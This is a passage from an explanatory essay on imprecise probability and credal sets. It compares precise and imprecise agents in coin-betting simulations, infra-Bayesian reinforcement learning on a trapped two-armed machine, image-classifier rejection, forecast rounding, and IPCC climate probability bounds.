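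Suppose she picks a number λ between 0 and 1 at random, acts on the probability λ × (lower end) + (1 − λ) × (upper end), and gives him the Brier penalty for that probability. If he applies the same λ to his own range when he works out his expected penalty, only an honest report is best for every λ. If his range is 0.2 to 0.8, for example, reporting 0.4 to 0.6 gives the right probability when λ is 1/2, but gives 0.6 instead of 0.8 when λ is 0. Singh and colleagues prove that randomising λ in this way makes the rule strictly proper.

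The proof depends on how the forecaster does this calculation. If every λ is equally likely, he expects a penalty of 0.22 from honestly reporting 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.25 from reporting exactly 0.5. But he gets 0.22 only by treating rain as more likely when λ is small, and λ is drawn at random, so it has no effect on the weather. The honest report's average penalty is 0.28 whether or not it rains, so a forecaster who noticed this would report 0.5. The method also needs a decision that is sensitive to small differences in probability. If the user only wants to know whether to take an umbrella, she may make the same choice for "0.6 to 0.8" and "0.7 to 0.9", so she can't reward him for reporting the right one.

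Another approach is to compare ranges with outcomes over many forecasts. Under a definition in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), interval forecasts are calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.2 to 0.8 on each of ten days passes if it rains on two to eight of them. Someone who says "0 to 1" every day always passes, so a useful test must also reward narrower ranges.

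## How the approaches perform when tested

An agent with a needlessly wide range of probabilities does worse when betting on repeated events, because she turns down bets she could have won. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe simulations of such bets in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* and report them in full in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024).

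### A thousand bets on an unknown coin

In each game, a simulated player sees four new tosses of a coin and may then bet on the fifth. The computer picks a price δ at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, and a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ. The player can also abstain and get 0. The player remembers all earlier tosses, so it has seen nine by the second bet. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The players know that this chance never changes, but not what it is.

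The precise player starts with the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and maximises expected payoff. The imprecise players start with a set of beta distributions from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), so their initial credence in heads ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. They condition every distribution in the set and choose by one of nine decision rules.

None of the nine other players beat the precise player. Some matched it for certain coins, but all did worse when the coin was strongly biased. The precise player was also the best at avoiding an overall loss. Abstaining often didn't protect players from such a loss, because it left them with fewer early winnings to cover their later losses.

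The published results are graphs, but we can work out the average payoffs from the rules. Suppose the true chance of heads is x, and a player bets on heads at any price below c and on tails at any price above it. Its average profit per bet is

x² − x + 1/2 − (c − x)².

Someone who knew the chance would set c = x, so the last term, a squared error like the Brier score, is what the player loses by not knowing it. A maximin player abstains at every price inside its range and so loses a further h², where h is half the range's width. The table compares these players with one that uses Hurwicz's rule with 3/4 of the weight on the best case. This player did best of the imprecise players.

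| | First bet, chance 0.5 | First bet, 0.7 | First bet, 0.9 | All 1,000 bets, 0.5 | All 1,000, 0.7 | All 1,000, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the chance | 0.250 | 0.290 | 0.410 | 250.0 | 290.0 | 410.0 |
| Precise, flat prior | 0.222 | 0.262 | 0.382 | 249.7 | 289.7 | 409.8 |
| Imprecise, Hurwicz | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.262 | 249.9 | 289.1 | 406.9 |
| Imprecise, maximin | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 245.2 | 284.5 | 402.2 |

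The precise player's advantage is large at first but less than 2% over the whole test. With a fair coin, the Hurwicz player is ahead by too little for the simulations to detect. Radzvilas and colleagues reply in a later paper that small advantages can still matter a great deal, for instance to a business that has to outperform its competitors.

### The ambiguity dilemma

Radzvilas and colleagues describe a general trade-off that they call the ambiguity dilemma. A credal set wide enough to represent an agent's ignorance well makes the agent learn slowly, and narrowing it to speed up learning hides how little the agent knows. Belief inertia, in which the agent does not learn at all, is the extreme case, but the simulations show a disadvantage even for sets that do allow learning.

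The lesson depends heavily on which set of priors the players start with. Their set is almost exactly the imprecise beta model with s = 100, whereas Walley recommended 1 or 2. After k heads in n tosses, the Hurwicz player prefers heads to tails whenever the price is below the midpoint of its range, (k + 50)/(n + 100). That midpoint is also the credence in heads of a precise Bayesian with a Beta(50, 50) prior, so she would make the same bets and lose the same amount, because both learn slowly.

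With s = 2, the midpoint is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the credence of the precise player with the flat prior. The Hurwicz player would make the same bets as that player, although its credence in heads on the first toss would span the whole range from 0 to 1. A maximin player with s = 2 would abstain about 3 times in 1,000 games, compared with 77 in the simulations.

The dilemma is therefore less serious for Walley than for Joyce, who would keep the slow learners in the set unless the evidence ruled them out.

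### Belief functions, the alpha-cut rule and calibration

Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, repeated the test with belief functions and seven decision rules. Players with belief functions did about as well as players with imprecise probabilities using the same rules. Maximin again earned the least. Interval dominance led to by far the most overall losses, because the player chose at random among the options the rule had not eliminated and therefore often bet on the wrong side.

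The two kinds of player also had very similar beliefs. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the imprecise players' range for heads was 0.200 to 0.984, and the belief-function players' was 0.206 to 0.976. This is unsurprising because the researchers first turned the tosses into a belief function using the imprecise players' own slow-learning formula. They then used Dempster's rule to combine it with a starting belief function that left 98% of its mass uncommitted, which changes very little. The test therefore shows that Dempster's rule can't speed up learning once that formula has weakened the evidence, but not how well the rule works when it combines the tosses themselves.

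*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tested the alpha-cut rule, which drops probability functions that predicted the evidence badly. With α = 0.75 and Hurwicz's rule, it did no better than ordinary conditioning. Suppose eight of the first nine tosses land heads and the price is 0.7. The precise player, whose credence in heads is 0.82, bets on heads, but the alpha-cut player bets on tails. The alpha-cut player could even pay 0.6 for a ticket on heads and 0.6 for one on tails, and so lose 0.2 however the coin lands.

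But their player applied the cut in an unusual way, comparing the functions' credences in the next toss, separately for heads and for tails, instead of how probable they had made the tosses so far. If we apply the cut to the nine tosses, the range for heads becomes about 0.80 to 0.94, and the player bets on heads as it should. The results are therefore a good argument against the version they tested, but not against the rule as Seamus Bradley and others describe it.

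Calibration did better, and with Hurwicz's rule it matched the precise player. In this approach, which comes from Henry Kyburg, the player uses a confidence interval for the coin's chance of heads as her range of probabilities. Peden and colleagues used 50% intervals, which are much narrower than the 95% intervals common in science. The range starts at 0 to 1 and shrinks to 0.25 to 1 after one head. But because the player doesn't update by conditioning, a series of bets at different times can guarantee her a loss.

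### What the players already knew

All these players knew that the tosses were independent and that the coin's bias never changed. These conditions suit a flat prior, which adapts quickly. Radzvilas and colleagues stress that the result doesn't favour precise credences in general, since a precise player with a badly biased prior can do worse than the imprecise ones. They leave open how the players would do if they were unsure whether the coin's bias was stable, or even which outcomes were possible.

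They also suggest, mistakenly, that the precise player would lose early bets on the total number of heads because it would expect about 2,500 in 5,000 tosses. Someone certain that the coin was fair would expect a total close to 2,500, but under a flat prior every total from 0 to 5,000 is equally probable.

### When the model may be wrong

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a setting where a wrong prior can be disastrous. Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that AI safety researchers have developed since 2020, uses maximin but replaces each probability function in the credal set with a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability function, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of value. The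 pair values a payoff f at

λ × E_μ(f) + b.

When the agent learns something that rules out some outcomes, she adds what her plan would have earned in those outcomes to b, whereas an ordinary credal set has no term for those earnings.

In the Ellsberg urn example, the maximin agent paid to exchange bet III (red or yellow) for bet IV (blue or yellow), then paid to change back when she heard that the marble wasn't yellow. Let y be the probability of yellow, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Both bets pay $100 on yellow, so the infra-Bayesian agent still adds 100y to the value of each after hearing the same news. Bet IV is then worth 100(2/3 − y) + 100y, or about $67 for every y. Bet III is worth 100/3 + 100y, which is about $33 at its lowest, so she keeps bet IV as she planned.

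This makes her a resolute chooser without requiring a rectangular set. But she now values her bets partly by what they would have paid if she had drawn a yellow marble, which she knows she didn't. Elga would probably object, as with Sally, that her choice shouldn't depend on things that can no longer affect her payoff.

In the main experiment, a gambling machine has two arms, one that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another that pays 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the better-paying arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more, but no probability for whether the world is risky. Regret is how much less the agent can expect to earn than someone who knows everything about the machine.

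| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.99 in risk | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in risk | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in risk | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian who badly underestimates the risk, and no better than one who estimates it correctly. When most worlds are safe, its caution leads to high regret because it pulls the worse arm almost every time. The Bayesian's median regret doesn't reflect a few disasters, but even if its regret were 960 in every risky world, that would add only about 10 to its average.

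The Bayesian's error also had to be extreme. Judging by the regrets, the trap goes off on about 1% of pulls, so in a risky world the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull. Ignoring what she might learn, a Bayesian with credence q that the world is risky will prefer the other arm if 0.7 − 10q is less than 0.3, or q is above 0.04. Someone who was unsure about the risk and settled on 0.05 would therefore have been cautious too. Aryal and colleagues didn't include an ordinary maximin agent with a credal set, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the extra term b.

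### Classifying images

Researchers in machine learning also use credal sets to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) starts with conformal prediction, which measures how well each candidate label fits a new image. A label's p-value is roughly the share of held-back test images whose correct labels fit no better. Keeping every label with a p-value above 0.05 gives a set that contains the correct label at least 95% of the time, provided the new images resemble the held-back ones.

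Chau and colleagues raise the largest p-value to 1 and treat the numbers as a possibility measure, which determines a credal set. One of their measures of its imprecision averages the logarithm of the number of labels kept over all possible cut-offs. They then rejected the most uncertain images first and recorded the accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 90%:

| Average accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
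|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal measure | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
| Best of three measures using plain probabilities | 87.31 | 97.68 | 85.30 | 86.88 |
| Best of three set sizes at a fixed cut-off | 86.08 | 95.96 | 84.29 | 87.06 |

The credal measure clearly beats counting labels at one cut-off, but its advantage over plain probabilities is less consistent. When Chau and colleagues scored the labels' fit in three other ways, the probability of the top label beat all five of their credal measures in every condition. The p-values are computed from the same network's probabilities, so the credal set adds little information about an image.

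Broader comparisons also find that the choice of representation isn't decisive. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark of methods for measuring uncertainty, both credal methods and methods using second-order distributions beat the baseline at deciding which images to reject. How the researchers built the underlying group of networks seemed to matter more than the representation. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the representation matters more for recognising images unlike those in the training data. A credal method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) beat all the methods it was compared with at that task, and Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, reports good results with a network that predicts belief functions. This makes sense, since the network has little evidence relevant to an unfamiliar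 image.

### Rounding human forecasts

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that rounding people's forecasts consistently made them less accurate. They took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and replaced the exact numbers with coarser ones that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts. Kaplan complained that someone who says 0.8 has no reason to prefer it to 0.79, but if the extra digits in these forecasts had been arbitrary, rounding them off should have done no harm.

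Rounding a forecast should reduce its expected accuracy only slightly. If events given a probability of p happen with that frequency, rounding p to r adds (p − r)² to the expected Brier penalty. For forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding each to the midpoint of its band adds about 0.0017 on average with seven equal bands and about 0.009 with three.

The study is good evidence that forecasters know more than words like "likely" convey, but it doesn't show that they have precise credences. Someone whose credence ranges from 0.6 to 0.7 can still report 0.65, and that may well be more accurate than rounding to 0.5 or 0.8. Friedman and colleagues compared exact numbers with coarser numbers, so they didn't score anyone's range. An average over hundreds of thousands of forecasts can't show that 54% is better than 55% for the stranger's bag.

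### Probability bounds in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, routinely uses probability bounds. It defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In its 2021 report on the physical science, the panel concluded that the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, and very likely between 2 and 5°C.

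These statements amount to a belief function with a mass of 0.66 on the narrower interval, 0.24 on the wider one and 0.10 uncommitted. By themselves, they allow a probability from 0 to 0.34 for more than 4 degrees, and from 0 to 0.10 for more than 5. Suppose a planner could build a defence that is useful only if doubling causes more than 4 degrees of warming. If it costs over 34% of the loss it would prevent, its expected value is negative under every probability in the range. If it costs less, its expected value could be positive or negative, and the planner needs more evidence or a decision rule.

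The bounds let governments with different stakes apply their own rules to the same report. This addresses Hill's worry about experts mixing their own caution into their probabilities. But nobody can check the bounds the way Radzvilas and colleagues checked their players, because there is only one climate and no series of similar bets.

### Matching the representation to the task

A precise distribution with a prior that adapts quickly is hard to outperform when an agent makes many small bets, gets regular feedback and knows how the outcomes arise. She can also model an unstable coin or a hidden trap, but only if she thinks of the possibility.

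Worst-case rules are more useful when one mistake can cancel out years of gains and the only way to find out about a danger is to risk it. Even then, the decision-maker has to choose which dangers to take seriously. If the infra-Bayesian agent had also allowed for a trap on the other arm, both arms would have had the same worst case, and maximin would not have favored the safe one.
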